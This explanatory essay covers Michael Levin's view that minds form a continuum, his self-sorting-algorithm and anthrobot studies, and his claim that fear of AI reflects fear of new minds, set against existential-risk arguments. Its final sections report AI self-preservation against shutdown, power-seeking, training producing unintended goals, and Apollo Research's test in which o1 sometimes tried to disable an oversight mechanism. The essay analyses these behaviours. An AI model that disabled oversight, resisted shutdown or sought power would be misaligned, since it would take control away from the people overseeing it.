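# Michael Levin on AI Risk and the Fear of New Minds

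## What does Levin mean by a mind, and what is the view based on?

Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University who argues that minds come in many degrees and can arise in many materials, from living cells to machines. He has applied this view to artificial intelligence (AI) in essays and interviews, where he says that much of the hostility to the idea of machine minds comes from fear, and that the main danger is human failure to understand and relate to new kinds of beings. Other researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they worry more about what the systems themselves might do. Levin's position on AI grew out of laboratory work on how cells build bodies.

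Levin trained in computer science as well as biology, and on his Tufts University page he calls himself "fundamentally (and by training), a computer engineer". His group is best known for xenobots and anthrobots. Xenobots are small moving clusters of cells from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. The magazine Grow reported in 2020 that they could perform simple tasks under the microscope. Anthrobots are clusters that form from human cells. Levin places this work in a field called diverse intelligence, the study of problem-solving and goal-seeking in any system, including cells, animals, machines and hybrids. He told the interview site Thought Economics that modern science applies the tests of behavioural science only to "brainy things", a restriction he rejects.

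Levin uses the word "mind" much more broadly than most people do. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) treats it as another name for an embodied cognitive system. He defines cognition as the computation between perception and action that lets a system draw on its past or anticipate its future. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik (2026) follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. For them, an agent is anything that can promote its goals, even if it is not conscious or alive, so a thermostat is an agent. They do not think cells are intelligent in the way people are.

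### The continuum claim

Levin's main argument starts from the fact that every adult was once a single cell. He argues that at no point between egg and adult did a mind suddenly switch on. In *Michael Levin*, a November 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compares the idea of such a point to the legal idea of an adult. Courts need a cut-off and have settled on 18, although nothing special happens on that birthday, and car rental companies, which study accident figures, put the age nearer 25. Levin accepts that babies and adults differ, but he objects that the word "adult" obscures the gradual process by which a baby becomes one. He thinks words like "living" and "cognitive" obscure gradual processes in the same way.

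Gradual development from egg to person rules out a sharp boundary along the way, but it leaves open whether the egg has a tiny mind or none at all. Night turns into day gradually too, and midnight is still dark. The argument also doesn't cover clocks or computer programs, which never grow into people. For those, Levin argues that bioengineers can combine living and manufactured parts in so many ways that any line between the two would have to run through a series of hybrids. That series likewise leaves open whether a fully manufactured system has a tiny mind or none. Levin wants experiments to settle where a given system belongs, and he describes systems in two ways meant to allow this.

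### The light cone and the spectrum of persuadability

Levin measures a mind by its cognitive light cone, which is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where a light cone marks the events a signal could reach. A bacterium responds to the chemistry immediately around it, while a person can work for decades towards something on another continent. Cancer is Levin's standard example of a cone that shrinks. Healthy cells coordinate with their neighbours, partly through electrical signals, on goals far larger than a cell, such as building an organ and then stopping. On Levin's account, a cell that loses this connection reverts to goals the size of one cell. It divides, and it moves wherever conditions suit it, treating the rest of the body as its surroundings.

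The spectrum of persuadability ranks systems by what changes their behaviour. Changing a mechanical clock requires understanding and altering its works. A thermostat's user only has to change the set temperature, without knowing how the heating reaches it. A trainer can use rewards and punishments to change an animal's behaviour without knowing what happens in its brain, and a human being may change course because of a reasoned argument. Levin treats a system's place on this scale as an empirical matter, which depends on how much prediction and control a method gives for the effort put in. Placing a system too high means attributing "hopes and dreams to thermostats", while placing it too low means micromanaging a system that could have done much of the work itself.

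Levin's best evidence that living tissue is more intelligent than most biologists assume comes from how bodies regrow and rearrange their parts. Levin and Resnik cite an experiment in which a stimulus during the first 24 hours led a vertebrate leg to regrow over a year and a half. A small trigger with a large effect doesn't prove intelligence, since a car's ignition button is also one. Tadpoles are stronger evidence, because when experimenters scramble the positions of their facial features, the features still move to roughly the right places as the animals become frogs. This fits James's definition of intelligence as reaching the same end by different means.

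### Numbers that sort themselves

Levin wanted a case with nothing hidden, because a critic can always suppose that cells contain some undiscovered mechanism. He chose sorting algorithms, short programs that put a list of numbers in order. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) gave each of 100 numbers its own copy of a sorting rule, in place of the usual central program. They used three rules. Under the bubble rule, a number swaps with either immediate neighbour if the two are out of order. Under the insertion rule, a number moves only left, and only once everything to its left is in order. Under the selection rule, each number has a target position, initially the far left, and swaps with the number there if that number is larger. Otherwise, the target shifts one place to the right.

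Zhang and colleagues then "broke" some numbers so that they either could not start a swap but could still take part in one, or could not move at all. The rules contained no instructions for handling either kind. The self-sorting arrays usually ended with some errors, but fewer than the centrally sorted ones.

The researchers also tracked how orderly each array was and found that order sometimes fell before it rose, which they call delayed gratification. They measured it by subtracting the order lost in a dip from the order gained after it, then dividing by the loss. For the bubble rule, the average rose from 0.24 with no broken numbers to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. The average for the insertion rule rose less, from 1.1 to 1.19, and the selection rule showed no clear trend. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin contrasts delayed gratification with the behavior of two magnets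 on either side of a piece of wood, which press against it and never go around it.

A four-number array under the bubble rule, with nothing broken, shows how such a dip can arise. The study measures order by counting the numbers that are larger than the one to their left, and it counts the first number as correct.

| Array | Numbers in order by the study's score | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
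| 2 4 1 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The score drops at the first swap and then recovers. But the last column, which counts every pair in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, falls at every step, because each bubble swap corrects exactly one such pair and leaves the order of all other pairs unchanged. By that measure, a bubble array never moves away from its goal, with or without broken numbers, and it resembles the magnets more than Levin allows.

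A number under the bubble rule also can't get round a completely fixed one, because it can only trade places with its neighbours. The numbers on either side of the fixed one therefore sort separately. That should leave about two errors, one on each side, and the measured average was 1.91. Numbers under the selection rule can jump past a fixed number, and those arrays ended with an average of 1.0 error. Levin's description of an array that sorts itself around the obstacle fits the selection-rule arrays fairly well. They are also the arrays in which more broken numbers brought no clear increase in delayed gratification.

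### Clustering

Levin attaches more weight to the result of mixing two rules in one array, which the researchers assigned to numbers at random. Neither rule included a way to check which rule a number or its neighbour was following. The mixed arrays still ended up sorted, and during the sorting, numbers with the same rule tended to group together.

A small array again shows how this can happen. In the array 4, 3, 2, 1, the 4 and 2 run the bubble rule and the 3 and 1 run the selection rule, so no two neighbours run the same rule. Suppose the 1 moves first. Its target is the far left position, which holds the larger 4, so the two swap. The array is now 1, 3, 2, 4, with both selection numbers on the left and both bubble numbers on the right. Then the 2 swaps with the 3, which puts the array in order, and the rules alternate again. The clusters formed on the first move and broke up on the second,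 without any attraction between numbers that run the same rule.

In the full experiment, the chance that neighbours shared a rule began and ended at 0.5. In between, it peaked at 0.72 for bubble with selection, 0.69 for selection with insertion, and 0.65 for bubble with insertion. In the control runs, the numbers carried two labels but all ran the same rule. Chance alone pushes the figure above 0.5 at some point in a run, and the control peaks were 0.65, 0.57 and 0.61 respectively. So the effect is real, but it is only 0.04 to 0.12 above the control.

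Zhang and colleagues suggest that clusters may form because numbers following a faster rule reach their places together while the others lag behind. An array running only the selection rule needed about 1,100 swaps to finish, against nearly 2,500 for either of the other rules. To test this explanation, the researchers allowed repeated values, ten copies each of the numbers 1 to 10, so that clusters could survive in a fully sorted array. Clustering lasted to the end in the two mixtures that paired selection with a slower rule, but it peaked early in the mixture of bubble and insertion, which are about equally fast. The researchers accept that differences in speed can explain the result.

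On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin says that sorting is what the programmer forces the array to do and that clustering "is what it wants to do". He calls clustering a side quest, his term for something a system does that its instructions neither require nor forbid, and he expects more complex systems, including language models, to have side quests of their own. He also says that clustering increased when repeated values reduced the pressure on the array. In the published figures, peak clustering rose in only one of the three mixtures, from 0.69 to 0.71, but the clusters lasted longer.

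Critics see no need to describe any of this as wanting. Hall (2026) attacked the sorting work in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, an episode of the podcast ToKCast, and vladiim summarises the complaint in a short forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* The complaint is that once each number follows its own rule, the researchers are studying a population of simple agents rather than the classical algorithm, and people have known since John Conway's Game of Life in 1970 that local rules can produce unexpected patterns. Fridman made a related point to Levin, that a theoretical computer scientist could probably prove from the rules that clustering must rise and then fall.

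Levin agreed at once, and said there was "no miracle", but replied that tracing a behaviour to its rules does not make the behaviour go away. Someone could in principle trace a painter's every movement to biochemistry, and there would still be a painting to discuss. Levin and Resnik argue more generally that every goal-directed act has some physical mechanism underneath it, and that the useful question is which level of description leads to new discoveries and gives the most control for the least effort.

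The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who is sympathetic to Levin's programme, took a middle position in Thoughtforms Life's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. Levin had asked whether numbers might cluster because a neighbour running the same rule is more predictable. Friston said the system could be described that way, and that this might help explain it to someone else, but that the mathematics does not require it. He said the system acquires a purpose "in conversation, but only in conversation".

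Levin is right that explaining something does not make it go away, and everyone in this dispute accepts that the clustering occurs. They disagree about whether "wants" adds anything. By Levin's own standard, the description should improve prediction or control. Here the ordinary explanation, that some rules are faster than others, correctly identifies the mixtures that stayed clustered. The study also defines a goal as a state that a system can reach despite a range of challenges, but Zhang and colleagues never scattered the clusters to see whether they would form again. Until someone does, calling the clustering a goal is an interpretation of a measured side effect.

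### The anthrobot wound

Levin also has a living example of a side quest. His group makes anthrobots from cells that line the human windpipe. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says the group placed some on a dish of neurons with a large scratch through it, and the anthrobots healed the wound. He stresses that this was the first thing the group checked for, so nobody had picked it out of a thousand attempts. He finds it encouraging that the first "intrinsic motivation" they noticed was benevolent, but he calls it an "N of one" and says the next twenty discoveries might all be harmful.

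The motive is Levin's interpretation of the observed healing. The lining of the windpipe repairs itself in the body, so these cells may simply be doing the same thing in a new place, although windpipe cells do not normally have neurons to repair.

### The "Platonic space"

Levin thinks the deeper puzzle is where such abilities come from. Evolution selected frog cells for making frogs, and no xenobots had existed for selection to act on. Anthrobots switch between four distinct behaviours, and he wants to know why there are four and not twelve. He says that calling the behaviours "emergent" only means that they surprised somebody.

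In *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence* and in a recorded talk, Levin proposes that bodies and machines draw on a structured, non-physical space of patterns. He argues from mathematics. Some cicadas come out every 13 or 17 years, which keeps them out of step with their predators because 13 and 17 are prime. No physical event could make those numbers not prime. He concludes that non-physical facts already shape living things, and he proposes that minds are patterns of the same general sort, only far more active. On this view, a brain is an interface through which such a pattern enters the world.

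Levin calls the idea "extremely radical" and says that few scientists like it. He also concedes that many physicists and mathematicians reject his starting point, that mathematical truths are discovered rather than invented. Even if they are discovered, the cicada example shows only that arithmetic limits which life cycles succeed, and it would take much more argument to conclude that minds exist apart from bodies.

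Levin says it would count against his view if decades of work brought no progress in linking the bodies people build to the behaviours that appear. He would then accept that the patterns are a "random grab bag". Finding such links would prove less than he hopes, because ordinary physical regularities could also produce them. His work in biology does not depend on the answer, and he said in 2022 that other scientists could pursue his hypotheses about cells without accepting that minds are everywhere.

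The conjecture matters most for how Levin thinks about machines. He says that organicists, who believe living things have something machines lack, enjoy the first part of his talk, in which living bodies seem to receive something special. He then tells them that even very simple programs receive some of it.

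## Why does Levin think people fear new minds?

Levin's claim about simple programs makes some listeners angry. He once gave a talk in India to engineers interested in spiritual matters, who loved the idea that cells have minds. When he extended the idea to computers, some objected that "dead matter" could not have such properties. He told the journalist Tharin Pillay for *Why Experts Can’t Agree on Whether AI Has a Mind* (2026) that he later received "nasty emails from a holy man".

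Levin explains such reactions most fully in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, a September 2024 essay in Noema magazine. He wrote it after readers from two opposing camps objected to an earlier Noema essay, which had placed humans and AI in the same space of possible minds. Mechanists, who want to explain living things by chemistry and physics alone, complained that he was attributing minds to mere matter, while organicists complained that he was putting living things on the same level as machines.

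The fear in the essay's title is mostly of the idea that minds form a continuum, rather than of anything an AI system might do. Levin says the earlier essay "was really not about AI at all", and he thinks the resistance isn't about AI either. He dismisses "facile stories of what could go wrong" in the future without saying which ones he means, and he doesn't discuss the technical arguments that advanced AI could escape human control or cause extinction.

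### The argument from insecurity

Levin says people once decided how to treat something by what it looked like, what it was made of and where it came from. In *Iain McGilchrist, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin #3*, a recorded conversation, he compares this method to knocking on an object. A metallic clang meant that it came from a factory and you could do what you liked with it, while a soft thud meant that you had better be kind to it. He thinks engineering has made this method useless. For example, a person whose brain was half silicon would look human but contain factory-made parts, so these criteria would conflict.

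Levin thinks people still defend a sharp line between real minds and machines because they are unsure of their own minds. He describes "a subconscious recognition that we do not understand ourselves", and he thinks AI raises questions that threaten comforting stories about why humans matter. In *A Cure For Mind-Blindness*, an interview with Hbar Journal, he says people often email him to say they learned from his papers that they are walking bags of cells and are now depressed. He thinks they have accepted that matter is dumb, so learning that they are made of it seems to make them dumb too. He tells them to carry on with whatever they were going to do before they read the paper.

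Levin also suspects that people fear new minds because they treat intelligence and love as scarce. He thinks they feel their own intelligence is worth less if many others have it. They also feel that they may receive less love if others are loved too, and that they may not have enough compassion to give if many more beings deserve it. He doubts that anyone reasons like this consciously. He argues that the result is an "only love your own kind" ethic, which he compares to older ways of excluding people for being different. He prefers the view that consciousness is an illusion in everyone, which he thinks is wrong but at least treats everyone alike.

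But some of what people would have to share is scarce. Levin pointed out to Pillay that anyone who wanted a billion snakes would have to breed them, while AI systems can multiply as fast as computing power allows. If each copy had a moral claim on people's time or money, even very compassionate people might not be able to meet them all. Levin's answer to scarcity is to "help grow the pot", but he doesn't say how fast it would have to grow.

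Levin illustrates the insecurity with a scene from the film *Ex Machina*, in which a programmer who has been testing a humanoid robot cuts himself to find out whether he is a robot too. Levin asks why the answer matters so much to the programmer. He thinks the man would feel "lesser" if he found gears under his skin, because he trusts the usual story about what gears cannot do more than he trusts his own experience. Levin thinks the man should instead conclude that gears can form true minds.

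But the programmer has other reasons to check. By that point in the film, he has discovered how his host treats the robots he builds. If the programmer were one of them, his memories might be false and his host might regard him as property. He could fear both possibilities without believing that a mind made of gears is inferior.

### Mind-blindness and language models

Mind-blindness, another of Levin's explanations, applies more directly to alarm about AI. It is his term for the human failure to notice minds in unfamiliar bodies or settings. In a talk called *Against Mind-Blindness*, he compares it to physics before the theory of electromagnetism, when lightning, magnets and visible light seemed unrelated. The theory united them and showed that human eyes respond to only a narrow part of the spectrum. Levin thinks people likewise recognise only minds that operate at roughly their own size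 and speed and that move in ordinary space.

He applies this to language models in *chat with Carlos E Perez about the TAME framework*, a recorded conversation with a writer on AI. If people could sense their own blood chemistry as richly as they see, he says, they would easily recognise the liver and kidneys as intelligent agents that solve problems all day. Because they can't, he says, they think of intelligence as something only humans and a few animals have, and so they are "freaked out" when a machine starts to talk.

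This differs from the explanation in the essay. Levin uses insecurity to explain why people deny that a machine has a mind, and mind-blindness to explain why people who do notice something mind-like in a language model find it so startling. In comparing mind-blindness with electromagnetism, he also assumes that the unnoticed minds exist. Physicists built instruments that detected radio waves, whereas Levin relies on experiments on behaviour, and critics dispute what those show, as they do with his sorting algorithms.

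Levin also tells Perez about emails from people who ask what they will do when AI is better than them at everything. He replies that he already assumes somebody is better than him at everything he does, and he does it anyway. That may help someone whose pride is hurt, but it offers little to someone who expects to lose an income.

### Whether the motive matters

Levin first argues that defenders of the line have no convincing criteria for where it falls, and then asks why they cling to it. That order is fair, because a belief can be true even if people hold it for bad reasons. But it makes his explanation of their motives depend on the claim that they have no good reasons.

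Some skeptics do offer reasons. For example, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, another Noema essay, that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Seth may be wrong, but speculating about his insecurities wouldn't prove that he is.

It is also easy to assign motives to people on any side of the debate. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a commentary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes some people's alarm to the attention and praise it brings them, and to a reluctance to contradict their earlier statements, but concedes that any specific person's motives are "hard to guess". Levin's explanation is especially hard to check because he says the reasoning is unconscious, so a critic who sincerely denies feeling insecure has not refuted him. Psychologists can still test some of what he says by measuring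 how people react to machines that seem to have minds.

### What studies of unease have found

Research on how people perceive minds usually separates agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to sense and feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reviews the results for machines. In one study, people rated a social robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but rated its experience about as low as a dead person's. In another, people rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and both ratings rose after they saw its answers to three brief prompts.

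Machines that seem to cross a boundary can also disturb people, as Levin would expect. *Understanding the Uncanny*, a 2017 study of reactions to robots, found that when it was unclear whether a figure was human or machine, people rated it as eerier and ended encounters with it sooner. Robots with a very human head on a mechanical body were among the most disliked. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* offers a reason besides appearance. People expect machines to calculate and plan, so a machine's agency rarely surprises them, but they regard feeling as a defining human trait.

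The claim about self-worth also has some support. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports experiments in which help from an AI threatened people's sense of themselves more than help from a human colleague did, even when they had asked for it. This suggests that being outperformed wasn't the only thing that bothered them.

The largest experiments cited here distinguish an AI's autonomy (its capacity to govern itself) from its sentience (its capacity to sense and feel), which Levin tends to conflate. In four preregistered experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI to 2,702 participants as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as autonomous raised the perceived threat from AI more than describing it as sentient, which had inconsistent effects on threat. Describing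 it as sentient did more to raise moral consideration, meaning people's willingness to count AIs among the beings whose treatment matters.

These results count against the idea that people hoard compassion, because participants became more willing to care about AIs after reading that a machine could feel. They only had to read a short description, however, and might be less generous if caring meant giving something up. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* reports similar evidence from a small laboratory experiment, in which 48 people watched a film while a robot brought them food, offered to tidy the room and asked for help. Most of them helped, and those who thought the robot was acting of its own accord did so sooner. The researchers did not assign those beliefs, so helpful people may have been more inclined to see the robot that way.

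Together, the studies suggest that people feel threatened by machines mainly when they perceive a kind of mind in them, especially one that acts for itself. Mind-blindness could still contribute to this fear if people who knew more kinds of minds would be calmer about machines. An experiment could test this by teaching people to recognise problem-solving in cells and then measuring whether language models alarmed them less. But a simpler explanation for the fear of autonomous machines is that they may do things people don't want.

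Surveys show that worry about AI is common but reveal less about its causes. Pauketat and colleagues cite a representative survey of US adults in 2021, in which 51% thought AI might harm them personally, 69% thought it might harm other people in the country and 65% thought it might harm future generations. These worries had grown by 2023, when 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Other surveys they cite found people worried about lost privacy, lost jobs, unethical behaviour by AI, machines becoming conscious and machines replacing humans. Fear of conscious machines fits Levin's account well, but people can worry about their jobs or privacy regardless of what they think a mind is.

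### The organicist reply

The psychiatrist and writer Iain McGilchrist defends a form of organicism that doesn't fit Levin's diagnosis. In his conversation with Levin and the researcher Richard Watson, he accepts that it can be useful to think of small parts of a living thing as mechanisms, but he denies that this works for the whole. He argues that you have to know what a mammal is to say what a spleen is, while a mechanical explanation only builds up from the parts. He also thinks that intelligence requires understanding, which in turn requires feelings, a body and the knowledge that you are going to die, and that even a fluent chatbot has none of these.

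McGilchrist's love extends beyond his own kind. When Watson asks whether a cockroach deserves more compassion than ChatGPT, he says it does. He also believes consciousness existed before life and draws no hard line between living and non-living matter. His main worry about AI is that people will come to think of themselves as machines. He adds that automated services, which cannot understand context, are already making daily life exhausting.

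Levin answers with the example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism that will learn to avoid a patch of harmful salt. He thinks this is a real experience, and McGilchrist grants that a single cell can value things. Levin expects that within a century somebody will build a paramecium from scratch that does everything a natural one does. He asks why its feelings would be any less real, and warns that denying them could lead people to ignore a being that deserves concern. McGilchrist replies that assembling a paramecium from the parts of others would only reverse an act of destruction. Levin then points to mixtures of two or three chemicals that already show unexpected problem-solving and contain no parts taken from living things.

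The paramecium example is a good argument against the view that only evolution can make a mind. It doesn't show that a computer program could have a mind, because an artificial paramecium would still have a body to maintain. Levin accepts much of this. He agrees with McGilchrist that today's AI lacks what they are looking for, and he suggests that what matters is an "existential struggle". A living thing has to construct itself, work out where it ends and the world begins, and find energy in time to survive. Engineers settle all of that for a robot in advance. The two men therefore agree more about present-day chatbots than Levin's essay suggests.

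Watson worries that people will assume AI is like us. He says it has enough layers of structure to resemble us on the surface, but that the resemblance doesn't go all the way down, whereas a cockroach's does. He thinks that assumption makes AI more dangerous than other machines. Levin agrees that misunderstanding whatever you are dealing with is extremely dangerous.

The philosopher Matt Segall admires Levin's work but objects to how Levin frames the dispute. In *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* (2024), on his site Footnotes2Plato, he writes that organicists have never denied that living things contain mechanisms. Segall can't tell whether Levin means that apparent machines are really organic, or that apparent organisms are really algorithms for engineers to hack. Levin rejects this choice in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*,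 where he says an orthopaedic surgeon should think of the body as a machine but a psychotherapist should not. In *Taming the Technological Dragon*, an earlier conversation with Segall, he describes words like "machine" as guides to what kind of relationship to have with a system.

If so, an organicist who calls a chatbot a machine is also recommending a way to deal with it. By Levin's standard, that recommendation is mistaken only if treating the chatbot as a mind works better, and appealing to fear can't show whether it does.

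### Hanson and the fear of descendants

The economist Robin Hanson also traces alarm about AI to a fear of difference, but he applies the idea directly to the extinction argument. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, an April 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he starts with ordinary human descendants. He says human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. If it does, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, and they may be powerful while we are still alive. In that sense they will be "unaligned" even if nobody builds advanced AI.

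Hanson then compares this with the scenario in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He finds the two surprisingly similar. The AI scenario replaces biology with "metal and math" and assumes much faster change, which he considers implausible. He concedes that a single dominant AI would be less likely than a society of successors to respect the property of older humans. One reader replied that the death of all humans seemed an important difference that Hanson had not clearly listed.

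In a later post, *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson gives an evolutionary explanation. Natural selection made people wary of creatures unlike themselves, but it also made them favour their children and grandchildren, even when those turn out very different. Few of our ancestors could do anything for more distant descendants, so selection didn't extend the favouritism that far. Hanson regards AIs as descendants because they inherit human stories, arguments and laws, and he thinks this wariness is misapplied to them. Levin attributes the fear to people's doubts about their own worth, but Hanson's explanation would apply even to people without such doubts. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson adds that some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and that people fear more when they know less.

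The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to Levin in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. Carlsmith says that the researchers most worried about AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, don't mind that AIs run on silicon and are generally happy to care about their welfare. This is a problem for Levin, because people can accept machine minds and still expect them to be lethal. Carlsmith adds that some differences justify fear. If your neighbour, unlike you, is willing to murder, you are right to worry when he gains power.

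Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about human descendants more seriously. He shares the discomfort with trying to control the values of future people, and he thinks researchers who want to shape the values of AIs should feel it too. But he says that if future humans really would hold values we would find horrifying even after careful thought, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to influence those humans as well, and no reason to stop worrying about AI.

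## How dangerous does Levin think AI is, and where do existential-risk researchers disagree?

Levin addresses the extinction argument most directly in his conversation with Perez, which is undated but probably from 2022 or later. Perez asked whether the race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work) is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Levin replied that many things could kill everyone, including things with no mind. He thought it "not impossible" that AI would cause serious trouble, but he thought that stopping research was impossible and wasn't the solution anyway. If AI did cause a major problem, he said, the reason would be "our refusal to learn to relate to other kinds of minds" rather than anything the AI did.

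Levin worries about more than software. He expects today's children to live among cyborgs, augmented humans and robots with living parts, and he says people can barely relate to other humans, let alone to beings like these.

### Leaded petrol

Later in the talk, Perez said that people fear an AI that quickly becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than any human. Levin responded by comparing the risk to leaded petrol. For decades, fuel companies added a lead compound to petrol to make engines run better, and exhaust fumes carried the lead into people's bodies. The lead harmed people without any intent to do so. Levin says people could likewise put software agents in charge of important things and suffer from failures they never anticipated, "because of our intelligence, not because of its intelligence".

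The comparison works for some disasters, such as a blackout that a faulty program could cause without having any goal of its own. It works less well for a system that pursues goals, and Levin's own definition of intelligence, the capacity to reach the same end by different means, helps explain why. An AI that was good at reaching its goals might find a way round whatever people did to restrain it. Refiners who took lead out of petrol didn't face that problem, because lead has no goals.

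The history of lead also counts against Levin's doubts about stopping, because governments ended the use of leaded petrol in cars by banning it. Levin's other example in the talk is the hole in the ozone layer, which countries tackled by agreeing in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. However, these bans applied to products rather than research, and manufacturers had substitutes. Bans could also take decades. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and drivers could still buy it in at least one country until 2021.

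### Side quests and misleading language

Levin has since given more specific reasons for concern in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, the earlier of his two Noema essays on AI. He writes that some possible minds "are dangerous" and that asking whether a system resembles a human mind doesn't reveal how risky it is. He grants that AI raises "a few unique problems", though he doesn't name them, and he calls it selfish to focus on what AI will do to us. He also points out that language models already have a powerful "body" in their human users, who move money and exploit natural resources because of the models' output. If so, a dangerous system wouldn't need a robot to act in the world.

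On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2025, Levin said that AI may draw on a region of his proposed space of patterns that has "never been embodied before". He expects the results to be extremely surprising. That prediction depends on his most speculative idea, but his related warning about language does not. He thinks a language model's output could be a "red herring", because its developers force it to produce language. Its side quests, the things it does that its instructions neither require nor forbid, might be unrelated to language. In living things, he says, evolution ties such abilities to what the organism needs. Nobody knows whether anything creates a similar connection in a language model.

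He developed the point in July 2026, when he told Thought Economics that developers make a model deny having a mind, so its denial may be no evidence of what is going on inside it. The same would be true of a model's claim that it meant no harm. He suggests testing systems' behavior with the methods psychologists use on animals. His group is applying such tests to other simple algorithms, but he admits it is hard to search for abilities when nobody knows what they will be. His evidence for side quests comes from systems like the self-sorting numbers, and he has not shown that language models have any.

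In the same interview, Levin said that people constantly make new things, from swarms of robots to financial systems, without knowing what properties they will have. He wants a science that can predict and shape the goals and abilities of new beings. "We're going to have to do this, or we're done for," he said. This is compatible with "not impossible", though it sounds much more alarmed. In both statements, he expects disaster if people fail to learn about new minds, but he doesn't say how likely that is.

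### Why others expect AI to seek power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out two of the main ideas behind the extinction argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A brilliant planner could therefore care only about counting grains of sand. Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and want to do it. Bostrom replies that even if a fully rational being would do this, a system could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational.

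His other idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its current goals, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and gains resources. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, says more bluntly on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a very intelligent system pursuing any goal will by default disempower other intelligent things in its way.

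The podcast's host raised the common objection that people could just turn the system off. Leahy's traditional answer starts with a robot ordered to fetch coffee as fast as possible. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell draws the usual conclusion that the robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. It therefore has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death.

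A reason to seek power isn't always decisive. A robot that can't plan beyond the kitchen has little use for a data centre, and trying to seize one might get it switched off sooner. The thesis is most worrying for systems that can pursue large goals over long periods, which in Levin's terms have a large cognitive light cone. When Fridman asked how to enlarge the light cones of AI systems quickly, Levin said his group was working on some of this with a company called Softmax. He describes a larger cone as a larger range of things to care about, but a goal such as counting all the sand on Earth could also give a system a larger cone.

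Bostrom's theses don't show that developers will give an AI a dangerous goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address that question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that engineers don't write goals into a modern AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and many different inner goals could lead to the same high scores. Once the system has options it lacked in training, it may act on a goal its developers never intended.

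Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the human taste for sweetness. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sugary foods, which supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that taste of sugar but supply almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would have struggled to predict such sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly strange preferences, and they think very few such preferences would be best satisfied by leaving humanity alive and in control of its resources.

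Critics reply that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, notice a bad tendency and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this works on weak systems. They worry about the first system powerful enough to resist correction, because developers would have tested their methods only on systems that couldn't. If the methods failed then, developers might not get a second attempt.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also worries about what training rewards. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he argues that training is good at producing what people can measure, which may drift from what they want. Training could also favour systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain it. In *My Views on "Doom"* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

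Some AI systems have already tried to escape human control in tests. For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 model a goal and let it discover an oversight mechanism that stood in the way. The model sometimes tried to switch the mechanism off. This fits Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require an AI to be malicious. But the researchers had strongly urged the model to pursue its goal, and the test doesn't show that a more capable system would try to take over.

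### What Levin shares with the extinction argument

Perez suggested that people fear extinction because they can't imagine an intelligence unlike their own, and so expect AI to treat them as humans have treated other species. In his paper, Bostrom starts from the opposite concern and warns readers not to assume that an AI would have human motives. He asks them to picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small cluster. Levin uses the same image for much the same purpose.

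Levin also gives his own examples of goals going wrong. In *Convergent Evolution*, a September 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz proposed training a model on data about people's food, sleep and exercise to predict how well they would feel. Levin said that if such a system optimised for feeling good, it would soon conclude that people should take a lot of heroin. His point was that people aren't sure what they want to optimise, and that AI will be good at optimising whatever they choose.

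Later in the episode, Levin discussed people merging into a collective intelligence and warned against assuming that a larger mind would look after its parts. A rock climber can have a wonderful day and meet personal goals without worrying about the skin cells left on the rock, which had no say in the climb. The extinction argument describes a similar relationship between humans and a superintelligence, which might destroy them without hostility while pursuing something larger.

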